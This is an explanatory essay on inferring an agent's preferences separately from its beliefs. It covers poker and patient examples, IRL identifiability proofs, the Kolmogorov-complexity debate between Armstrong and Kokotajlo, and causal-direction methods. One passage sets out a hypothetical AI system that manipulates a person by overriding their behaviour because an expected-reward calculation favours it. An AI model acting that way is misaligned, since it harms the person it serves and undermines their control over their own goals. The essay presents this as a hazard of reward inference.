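# Separating an agent's preferences from its beliefs using independence of mechanisms

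## Preferences, beliefs, planners and causal mechanisms

Preference inference means using an agent's actions to work out what it wants. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The task is hard because an action depends on the agent's preferences, its beliefs about the world and how it turns the two into a choice, while an observer usually sees only the action. A principle from causal inference, the study of how to tell cause from effect in data, might help. Under this principle, the separate processes that generate a set of data carry no information about one another. If wanting, believing and planning are also separate processes, an observer might be able to use the principle to tell them apart.

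*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, uses a hand of poker to show why preferences are hard to separate from beliefs. Armstrong credits the example to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a game of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two cards that give him a straight flush. Bob has raised, and Alice can call or fold. She may think Bob is very unlikely to have those cards and expect to win, or she may take his confident play as a sign that he has them and expect to lose. Her motive is also unclear. She may want the money, or she may be romantically interested in Bob and think that a win will put him in a better mood for her advances later in the evening.

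| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the money | call | fold |
| Alice wants Bob to win | fold | call |

An observer who sees Alice call can strike out two of the four combinations and has no way to choose between the other two.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) supplies most of the vocabulary for such cases. The environment is the set of states an agent can be in, together with the rule by which its actions change them. Alice's environment is the cards, the bets and the rules of the game. The policy, π, gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. However long we observe an agent's behaviour, we can learn only its policy from it. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants numerically. Beliefs are the agent's model of its environment,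 which may be wrong. The planner, p, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann put all of a person's rationality and bias into the planner, so their planner includes beliefs, though other work lists beliefs separately.

A planner p and a reward function R form a decomposition of the observed policy π if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π. Alice's call has stranger decompositions than the two in the table. One pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π. Another pairs a planner that always chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else. Both are degenerate pairs, which fit trivially because all the information is in the planner or all of it is in the reward. A negated pair reverses the reward and has the planner minimise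 it instead of maximising it, which leaves the policy unchanged. The negated version of a money-loving Alice wants to lose money, expects to win the hand, and reliably picks the action that serves her worst. Armstrong and Mindermann used pairs like these to prove that behaviour is not enough to recover the reward, even with a preference for simple explanations.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, accepts that watching Alice for longer, for example when Bob flirts or when she glimpses his cards, would convince most people that they knew what she wanted. They would be convinced because people interpret one another through many shared assumptions about what humans are like. Without those assumptions, her behaviour can't rule out an agent that wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly like a money-lover, even though such an agent wouldn't be recognisably human. Assumptions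 of this kind, about what counts as a preference or a mistake, are called normative assumptions, and nobody can deduce them from behaviour. Asking Alice doesn't remove the need for them, since she has good reasons to mislead people about both her love life and her poker strategy.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes an environment and a record of someone's actions, and infers a reward function that would explain them. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe the usual method in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The method assigns a prior probability to each candidate reward function and computes the policy of an agent that pursues that function well. It then raises the probability of the candidates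 whose policies make the recorded actions likely.

The middle step needs a planner, and most methods assume one. The standard choice is a planner that is rational apart from random noise. It takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), where Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action and σ sets the amount of noise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists who study sequences of choices arrived at the same formula independently. These economists instead interpret the noise as temporary influences on the agent's tastes that the agent can see and the observer can't.

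When the assumed planner is wrong, the method compensates by inferring the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they like walking. Similarly, a person who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

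Steinhardt and Evans's worked case concerns planning more than belief. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it to the last day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to the daily choices. The first assumed a rational agent with noise, and after six days of delay it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. The second allowed for the possibility that the person gives too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never assigned such a high probability to that explanation. The second model did better because its designers already knew about procrastination and built it in. This limits the approach, since nobody has a complete list of human errors.

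The separation is useful for two practical reasons. One is that it can help a system serve a person's wishes without copying their mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) examines common assumptions in the field, including the idea that an AI system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. A program that imitates the cafe-goer will walk to a closed cafe, while a program with the right reward and better information will suggest an open one. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is the better thing to learn when a system has to outperform the people it learns from.

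The other reason is to predict what people will do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that the effect of a lower one can't be seen directly in past data. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners want, using a model of how people buy and trade cars under the existing tax, and then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. By their calculation, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A degenerate pair is useless for this purpose. If the reward is 1 for whatever people did before, and the planner picks the rewarded action, the prediction is that people will keep doing the same thing in the same state, however the consequences change.

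Inverse reinforcement learning also works at scale when the assumed planner is roughly right. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, and that the quality of recommended routes rose by 16 to 24 percent. Most drivers choose routes tolerably well. The method has more trouble with decisions that people often get wrong, which are also the ones they would most like help with.

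### When data fix an answer

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 5 for a raffle ticket, and that this limit equals the buyer's believed chance of winning multiplied by the prize's worth to the buyer. A chance of 0.5 and a prize worth 10 fit this limit, but so do a chance of 0.25 and a prize worth 20. More sales of the same ticket to the same buyer would not show which pair is correct, so the product is identifiable but the chance and the worth separately are not.

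The economist Charles Manski wrote in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so researchers commonly assume particular expectations and solve for the preferences. They often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Manski recommended asking people for their subjective probabilities instead. Researchers can also assume the preferences and solve for the beliefs. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so one can treat the reward as known and ask what beliefs would explain where the player aims each serve. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues that does this, with some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs.

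A change in the situation can also help. Suppose the organiser of the raffle announces that the chance of winning is 0.4, and the buyer accepts the figure. If the buyer's limit drops from 5 to 4, the prize is worth 10 and the earlier belief was 0.5. If the limit rises to 8, the prize is worth 20 and the earlier belief was 0.25. The calculation works only if the announcement changes the buyer's belief but not how much the buyer values the prize. An assumption that some observed factor changes beliefs but not preferences, or the reverse, is called an exclusion restriction. Economists also use exclusion restrictions to measure other hidden quantities. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) compares situations in which a choice has the same immediate payoff, so differences in behaviour reflect what the agent expects later and how much the agent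 cares about it.

The problem arises for AI systems trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that this training can produce useful policies even though the comparisons only partly determine the underlying reward.

### Mechanisms and their independence

Exclusion restrictions require outside knowledge in each case. Causal inference has a more general principle, the independence of mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule by which causes produce one part of a system. According to the principle, a system's mechanisms carry no information about one another and can change separately.

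*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the independence of mechanisms with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, so higher stations are colder. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so their records differ. But the rule that gives temperature from altitude is a matter of physics and should be much the same in both countries, so one can swap one country's altitudes for the other's and keep the rule. A rule that gives altitude from temperature would have to differ between the countries, because the likely altitude of a station with a yearly average of five degrees depends on how many high stations the country has. Only the description that follows the direction of cause and effect splits into parts that can change independently.

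Schölkopf and von Kügelgen distinguish two senses in which mechanisms can be independent. They are independent in influence if changing one leaves the others unchanged, and independent in information if knowing one reveals nothing about another. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) stresses that neither sense is ordinary statistical independence. For example, altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, but the distribution of altitudes shares no information with the rule that turns altitude into temperature.

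Two notions from computer science make "no information" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which amounts to the size of the best possible compressed file. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The algorithmic mutual information of two objects is the length saved by describing them together:

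I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

Suppose a planner takes 500 bits to describe and a reward function takes 300. If the shortest description of both takes 800 bits, they share no information. If it takes 650, they share 150 bits. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, built a theory of causal inference on this shared information. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) gives the resulting definition that two mechanisms are independent when describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately. No program can compute the length of the shortest description, K, in general, so applied work uses testable substitutes such as the additive noise model, in which an effect equals a function of its cause plus noise independent of that cause.

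The idea also applies to Alice, whom *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* models as a short poker program. One part estimates her chance of winning by mixing two rules of thumb, weighted by a number *a*. Another line compares that estimate with a threshold, using either a "greater than" or a "less than" sign. The program with *a* = 1 and "greater than" calls, and so does the program with *a* = 0 and "less than". Although their outputs match, the first seems to want to win and expect to, while the second seems to want to lose and expect to. A programmer can change the sign without changing *a*, and knowing *a* doesn't help predict the sign. In this toy case, belief and preference look like separate mechanisms, at least to someone who can read the code.

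An observer of an agent's behaviour can't read the agent's code. Suppose the agent's true reward function, beliefs and planning procedure are separate mechanisms that share no information. Can the observer then identify the true decomposition, among all those that produce the observed policy, by requiring the mechanisms to be independent?

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) treats "Agent A has preferences R" as an interpretation that an observer chooses, not a fact about the world, and so would object to calling any such attribution "true". Armstrong was replying to a reader, Veedrac, who had argued that a person competently pursuing a good outcome and a person incompetently pursuing a bad one might differ physically even if they behave alike. Using independence of mechanisms to separate preferences from beliefs requires something like Veedrac's view, because if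 nothing inside the agent corresponds to a reward function, there is no mechanism to identify.

Even if a true decomposition exists, two questions remain, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether independence would be sufficient to identify that decomposition. This calls for a proof that assumes independence holds exactly and works out how many decompositions satisfy it. The second is whether independence holds in real agents, which is an empirical question. Even for physical systems, supporters of independence treat it as a hypothesis. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) calls it an additional conjecture about how nature is organised, and *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) calls it an empirical premise that holds approximately and in many natural environments. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) gives an extreme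 exception, a virtual-reality headset that tracks the wearer's head and adjusts the picture to match. The scene then depends on where the wearer looks, because an engineer designed it to.

Agents may contain similar links that no engineer put there. In wishful thinking, for example, people's preferences help to shape their beliefs. If Alice expects to win partly because she wants the money, her belief and her motive share information, and a method that searches for the decomposition with the least shared information could miss the correct one.

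## Proofs that behaviour alone does not separate preferences from beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy but cannot see inside the agent. Watching more behaviour would therefore add nothing. The policy specifies one action for each state, and a reward function assigns each pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1. The observer's only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

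### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof needs only the "indifferent" planner, which outputs π whatever reward it receives. Even a complete record of what a person does therefore rules out no account of what the person wants. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that outputs π for at least one reward remains possible.

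Observers of rational agents already faced two milder ambiguities. First, adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how the agent ranks outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. Second, an observer may have seen the agent in too few environments, but observing it in more solves this. The ambiguity about planners can remain however many environments the observer sees, because an indifferent planner can contain the agent's behaviour in all of them.

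To the two degenerate pairs described earlier, Armstrong and Mindermann add a third, which uses an "anti-greedy" planner.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π for every reward | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

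Under the indifferent pair, a person who drinks coffee every morning has no desires. Under the greedy pair, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing at each moment. Under the anti-greedy pair, the person hates everything they do and reliably chooses the worst option.

The anti-greedy pair is the negated version of the greedy pair, and every other decomposition also has a negated version that fits the behaviour equally well. A negated pair can be harder to dismiss than a degenerate one because it may contain a detailed and accurate list of everything that matters to a person, but with every sign wrong.

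### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose an AI system has to act for a person whose reward function it can't identify. The system's regret is the most reward it could have obtained for the person, minus what it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, who had studied agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward. They conclude that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in its environment.

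A system that knows only the person's behaviour can't guarantee a regret below M/2, where M is the largest possible regret. M is the gap between the best and worst policies under some reward function R, and the system's own policy scores somewhere within that gap. If it scores in the lower half, its regret under R is at least M/2. If it scores in the upper half, its regret under −R is at least M/2, because the worst policy under R is the best under −R. Both R and −R fit the person's behaviour, so the observer can't rule out either. With two buttons worth 1 and −1 in an unknown order, pressing the wrong one has a regret of 2, and choosing by coin toss has an expected regret of 1, which is M/2.

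*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever performs best under the worst reward function that still fits the data. This caution helps more when the data have ruled out some reward functions. If every reward function still fits, it amounts to tossing the coin.

A system that is unsure of a person's reward function may also have a reason to manipulate that person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a system that can either leave a person alone or override their behaviour, so that the person pursues a new goal of the system's choosing. Two readings fit the resulting behaviour. On the first, the system has forced the person away from what they want. On the second, the person's reward function always favoured the new goal in those circumstances, and they are now pursuing it rationally. Suppose the system gives the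 second reading a probability of only 1 percent. Leaving the person alone yields 10 units of reward on either reading. Overriding them yields 9.9 on the first reading and 30 on the second, because the new goal is easy to satisfy. The expected reward from overriding is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 30, or about 10.1, so a system that maximises expected reward will override.

### Preferring simple explanations

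When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the simplest decomposition would also be the right one, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K.

Any decomposition can generate the policy with one short added instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. A degenerate pair is barely longer than that description. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes 10,000 bits, and the instruction to run a planner on a reward takes 50. Every decomposition then takes at least about 9,950 bits. The indifferent pair needs the 10,000-bit program plus a short wrapper that makes the planner ignore the reward and sets the reward to zero. If the wrapper also takes 50 bits, the pair takes about 10,050 bits, which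 is at most about 100 more than the shortest decomposition. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need different wrappers of similar length. Negating both halves of a pair is another short operation, so a negated pair is about as long as the original.

In these proofs, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the wrappers and the negation briefly, as ordinary programming languages can. They need this assumption because the length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward function.

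Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out the degenerate pairs. Adding a penalty for running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair is slow because its planner has to call the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it and the third pair can also be fast if the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, in whatever proportion balances the two halves.

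Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. One is that a realistic planner has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captures this bias has to include its strength for each product. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and participants in a study of a puzzle about gambles disagreed over which choice was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Any particular decomposition implies an answer to such disagreements, and Armstrong and Mindermann take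 this to mean that it contains information beyond the policy.

### Could the true pair be the shortest?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the proofs but challenged the conjecture. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so a program for the pair has to generate the policy. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's policy is to run their true planner on their true reward function. In that case, the shortest program for a degenerate pair contains the true pair plus a wrapper, so it is longer than the program for the true pair.

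Small differences in length matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the wrapper makes the degenerate pair 50 bits longer than the true pair, the true pair is about a thousand trillion times more probable. The degenerate pairs can therefore be provably close to the minimum length and still be far less probable than the true pair. Kokotajlo added that the informal arguments show only that the true pair is complicated, and human behaviour is complicated too. He also thought that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions.

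Armstrong replied that the true pair determines which behaviours are biases, while the policy leaves this open. For example, paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is a bias, but paying more because it tastes better is not. The degenerate pairs give very little information about biases, because no behaviour is a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs and every behaviour is one under the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong compared the degenerate and true pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second intricate one, the second file must be larger unless the first picture largely determines the second.

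Kokotajlo answered that this assumed the point in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy already runs a planner on a reward function, the biases follow from what the program already contains, and the second picture adds almost no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but it would mean that some simple procedure extracts the biases from the policy, and Armstrong counted the long failure to find one as evidence against it.

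A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity shows exactly where they disagree. The pair determines the policy, so, up to a small constant,

K(p,R) = K(π) + K(p,R | π*)

where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of further bits needed to specify the true pair once that program is available. Kokotajlo's hypothesis makes the term nearly zero, and Armstrong's conjecture makes it large. No one can compute it. The failure to find a simple procedure is weak evidence about its size, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either, and a procedure that works on that program might be useless without it. Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis, and argued only that Armstrong and Mindermann had failed to refute it. He expected the simplest model of a brain to have many components, which would leave people arguing about which of them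 count as the reward.

Armstrong also distinguishes attributing preferences from predicting behaviour. We look for a person's preferences in order to satisfy them, but a program that predicts the person perfectly may have no component that corresponds to a preference. This gives us less reason to expect the shortest program to contain the right decomposition, though it still might.

The negated pair is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo argued that "about as long" does not mean "equally long", and that adding a twist to a theory generally makes it slightly longer. This argument works for a wrapper around a policy, which is plainly an addition. It applies less clearly to negation, because negating a pair twice restores it, so either version could be the one with the twist. An instruction to find the highest number is no longer than one to find the lowest. A few bits that depend on the programming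 language could therefore decide whether the observer attributes to a person their actual wishes or the exact opposite.

### Any beliefs fit a softmax agent

An observer might respond by ruling out strange planners. Suppose the observer knows that the agent plans well apart from random noise, following the softmax rule that is standard in inverse reinforcement learning. The observer also knows the amount of noise, σ, and the discount factor, β, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each period of delay. Only the agent's beliefs and reward function are unknown. A softmax agent's choices reveal more than a perfectly rational agent's, because their frequencies show how much the agent prefers one action to another as well as which action it ranks first.

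Write q(s'|s,a) for the probability that the agent assigns to reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, and V(s) for the value the agent places on being in state s. Three equations describe the agent:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E_q[V(s')]

V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ)

The first equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value the agent expects afterwards, where E_q is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs. The second defines the value of a state as a smoothed maximum over the values of the actions available there. The third gives the probability that the agent takes each action.

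Now take any policy that gives every action some positive probability. Choose any beliefs q and any value function V, and define the reward as

r(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s) − β E_q[V(s')]

Putting this reward into the first equation cancels the terms that contain beliefs and leaves Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s). The right-hand side of the second equation then becomes V(s) + σ log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1, so the second equation holds. With β below 1, the equations have only one solution for a given reward and given beliefs, so V is this agent's value function. The third equation then gives the policy π. An observer who knows the planner, the noise and the discount factor can therefore attribute any beliefs to the agent and still explain its behaviour perfectly.

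Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this formula in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for an agent that knows the true transition probabilities. Their proof requires only that these numbers are probabilities, so it also works with the agent's beliefs, even if they are wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a patient is either ill or well and each day takes a pill or skips it. The patient takes it 80 percent of the time when ill and 50 percent of the time when well. Let σ = 1 and β = 0.5, let the value of being ill be zero, and suppose the patient, once well, expects a 90 percent chance of staying well with or without the pill. Four very different patients would behave this way.

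| Patient | Believed chance of recovery with pill / without | V(well) | Reward when ill: pill / no pill | Reward when well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants health and trusts the pill | 0.9 / 0.1 | 3.47 | −1.78 / −1.78 | 1.21 |
| Wants health, thinks the pill is useless and likes taking it | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.47 | −0.40 / −1.78 | 1.21 |
| Wants illness and thinks the pill prevents recovery | 0.1 / 0.9 | −3.47 | −0.05 / −0.05 | −2.60 |
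| Cares only about the immediate act | any / any | 0 | −0.22 / −1.61 | −0.69 |

For the first patient, the reward for taking the pill when ill is log 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 3.47 = −1.78, and the reward for skipping it is log 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 3.47 = −1.78. The rewards are equal, so this patient is indifferent to the pill itself and takes it only for its expected effect. The patient who wants illness is also indifferent to the pill, but has the opposite desire and the opposite belief, much as Alice could at the poker table.

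In the last row, V is zero in both states, so the term that contains beliefs is also zero and the reward reduces to σ log π(a|s). This reward function therefore fits the patient's behaviour whatever the patient believes the pill does. It is the softmax counterpart of the greedy degenerate pair, because it stores the whole policy in the reward. Rawat and Rust note that an analyst can always obtain a perfect fit this way, but that the result generally differs from the true reward. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

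The four patients would no longer all behave the same way if their beliefs changed. Suppose a doctor convinces each of them that the pill has no effect on recovery. When ill, the patient who wants health and trusted the pill would now take it half the time, and so would the patient who wants illness. The other two would still take it 80 percent of the time. If the doctor instead convinced the patient who wants illness that the pill raises the chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.9, that patient would take it only 20 percent of the time.

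The softmax assumption excludes some reward functions, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem excludes none. For example, a patient who dislikes the pill but usually takes it when ill must value one state above the other and believe that the pill affects which state comes next. But the assumption excludes no beliefs. The patient's policy supplies only two independent numbers, one for each state, while the reward function and the beliefs each have four unknowns, one for each combination of state and action.

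### When the beliefs and the planner are known

A milder ambiguity remains if the observer knows the beliefs too, for example because the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the classical result, which economists proved first. Two reward functions lead to the same softmax policy exactly when their difference has the form

Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')]

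for some function Φ that depends only on the state. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping. The agent receives Φ(s) for being in the present state and pays back the discounted Φ of the next one. In the following period it receives Φ for that next state, which cancels the payment. Over the whole future, everything cancels except Φ of the starting state, and the agent collects that amount whatever it does. The extra term therefore gives it no reason to change its behaviour.

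When the beliefs are known, shaping leaves one free number for each state, which makes two for the patient, compared with six when the beliefs are also unknown. With two free numbers, the observer still can't determine the patient's motive. Even if the observer knows that the patient trusts the pill, the rewards in the first and last rows of the table both fit the behaviour, so the patient could be taking the pill to get well or for its own sake.

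Economists often remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a classic study of bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model fixes the replacement cost in advance. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust consider it far from harmless, because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about new circumstances.

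The patient example supports Rawat and Rust's concern. Suppose the first row is correct, so the patient wants health and trusts the pill. The observer knows the patient's beliefs but assumes that skipping the pill has a reward of zero in both states, which implies that being well is no better in itself than being ill. Solving the equations then gives a reward of about 2 for taking the pill when ill and 0 when well, so the observer concludes that the patient enjoys the pill when ill. If the patient then learned that the pill does nothing, the observer would predict that they take it 88 percent of the time, but they would actually take it 50 percent of the time.

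If the observer instead assumed that the reward depends only on whether the patient is ill or well, they would recover the correct reward up to a constant. This assumption works because the patient has no feelings about the pill, but the observer can't learn this from the policy. Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, with the same reward in both, can also remove the ambiguity left by shaping.

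### Probability and state-dependent utility

Decision theorists found a similar problem in much simpler choices, without any planning over time. They study bets, or "acts", that pay different amounts depending on which state of the world turns out to be real. An agent with beliefs μ values a bet f at

Σ_s μ(s) u_s(f(s))

where f(s) is what the bet pays in state s and u_s is the utility of payments in that state. Utility is state-dependent if the same payment can be worth more in one state than in another.

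*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) shows how any other beliefs can explain the same choices. If we replace the agent's beliefs μ with beliefs μ′ that give every state a positive probability, and multiply the utility in each state s by μ(s)/μ′(s), the product of probability and utility in each state stays the same. The agent then ranks every bet as before, so we can't tell which beliefs it holds even from a complete record of its choices among bets. The raffle buyer in the previous section posed the same difficulty, since what the buyer would pay depended only on the product of the chance of winning and the prize's worth.

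Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband has been paralysed by a serious illness. She privately believes that he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she will pay at most $10,000 for the policy. An analyst who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will infer that she thinks he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. In fact, an extra dollar is worth 81 times more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together than if he doesn't. If his employer relies on the inferred figure and will extend his contract only when the chance of recovery exceeds 80 percent, the employer will wrongly extend it.

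Researchers often ask people for probabilities and reward answers that turn out to be close to the truth. This doesn't solve the problem, since such a payment is itself a bet. Under a standard scheme of this kind, the woman does best by reporting 90 percent, because she cares far more about the payment she would receive if her husband recovered.

The usual solution is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. Robert Aumann raised the problem in letters to Leonard Savage, whose theory relied on that assumption. Savage conceded that it was serious and wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." Some theorists have replied that the true beliefs don't matter, since every version of the beliefs and utilities predicts the same choices among bets. Tsakas answers that people want beliefs for other purposes. An investor who consults a property expert about future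 house prices wants the expert's opinion, not a prediction of which house the expert will buy.

Tsakas proposes asking about something else that is connected to the state but in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50 percent chance of receiving a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment can reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose they show that she would put the chance he had the placebo at 25 percent if he recovered and 56.25 percent if he didn't. For these to average to 50 percent, she must give him a 20 percent chance of recovery in the trial. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery with the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 10 percent. A placebo changes nothing, so this is her original belief about his chance of recovery. The method relies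 on an exclusion restriction, which is that the treatment matters to her only through her husband's health. Her choices can't confirm this, and it would fail if, for example, she feared the drug's side effects.

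## How independent mechanisms reveal causal direction, and how well this works

Causal inference has a similar problem to preference inference. When two variables vary together, the data usually fit both a model in which the first causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. Researchers have used the independence of mechanisms to choose between the two models, and have tested the results on data whose causes they already knew.

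### Why a correlation has no direction

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) lists several explanations for a correlation between X and Y. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. For example, countries with more breeding storks have more human births, probably because larger countries have more of both. The correlation may also come from how the data were selected. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that the cars with good batteries tend to have broken starter motors, although neither part affects the other. To concentrate on direction, the paper assumes that either X causes Y or Y causes X, with no common cause, selection or feedback.

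Even then, the data may fit both directions equally well. Suppose X follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + E, where E is Gaussian noise that is independent of X and also has mean 0 and variance 1. We get exactly the same joint distribution if Y comes first, with mean 0 and variance 2, and X = Y/2 + E′, where E′ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1/2 that is independent of Y. An observer who can't intervene therefore can't tell the two models apart, even though they predict different results if someone forces Y to equal 10. X stays centred on 0 in the first model, while its centre moves to 5 in the second.

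The same problem arises when relationships aren't linear. If we compute each person's weight percentile among people of the same height, the percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so weight is a function of height and independent noise, with the percentile as the noise. The same construction makes height a function of weight and independent noise. Mooij and colleagues use it to show that unrestricted models fit in both directions, much as an unrestricted planner fits any reward function. An observer has to restrict the functions to tell which direction is causal.

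### Additive noise models

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, proposed the restriction

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X

In an additive noise model, Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X. The function f can be almost any curve and N can have almost any distribution, but X can only shift Y up or down, not change the spread or shape of the noise. Hoyer and colleagues proved that, with this restriction, a model in the opposite direction, X = g(Y) + M with M independent of Y, almost never produces the same data. If the data fit an additive noise model in only one direction, that direction is probably the causal one.

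Their proof assumes that the probability densities are positive everywhere and that the densities and f are smooth enough to differentiate three times. Write ξ for the logarithm of the density of X, and ν for the logarithm of the density of the noise. If a backward model exists, then

ξ‴ = Aξ″ + B

wherever ν″f′ is not zero. The function and the noise determine A and B:

A = f″/f′ − f′ν‴/ν″

B = ν′(f‴ − (f″)²/f′) + f′f″(ν′ν‴/ν″ − 2ν″)

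Here ξ and f are evaluated at x, and ν at y − f(x). Once f and the noise are fixed, this is a third-order linear differential equation for ξ. The values of ξ, ξ′ and ξ″ at a single point determine its solution. Apart from some technical cases, the distributions of X that allow a backward model therefore occupy at most three dimensions of an infinite-dimensional space. For a backward model to exist, the distribution of the cause would have to match the function and the noise very precisely, which we should not expect if the mechanisms are independent.

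*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) uses the same equation in its condition for identifiability. If the function f isn't constant, and f, the cause and the noise don't satisfy the equation, the joint distribution determines the causal direction.

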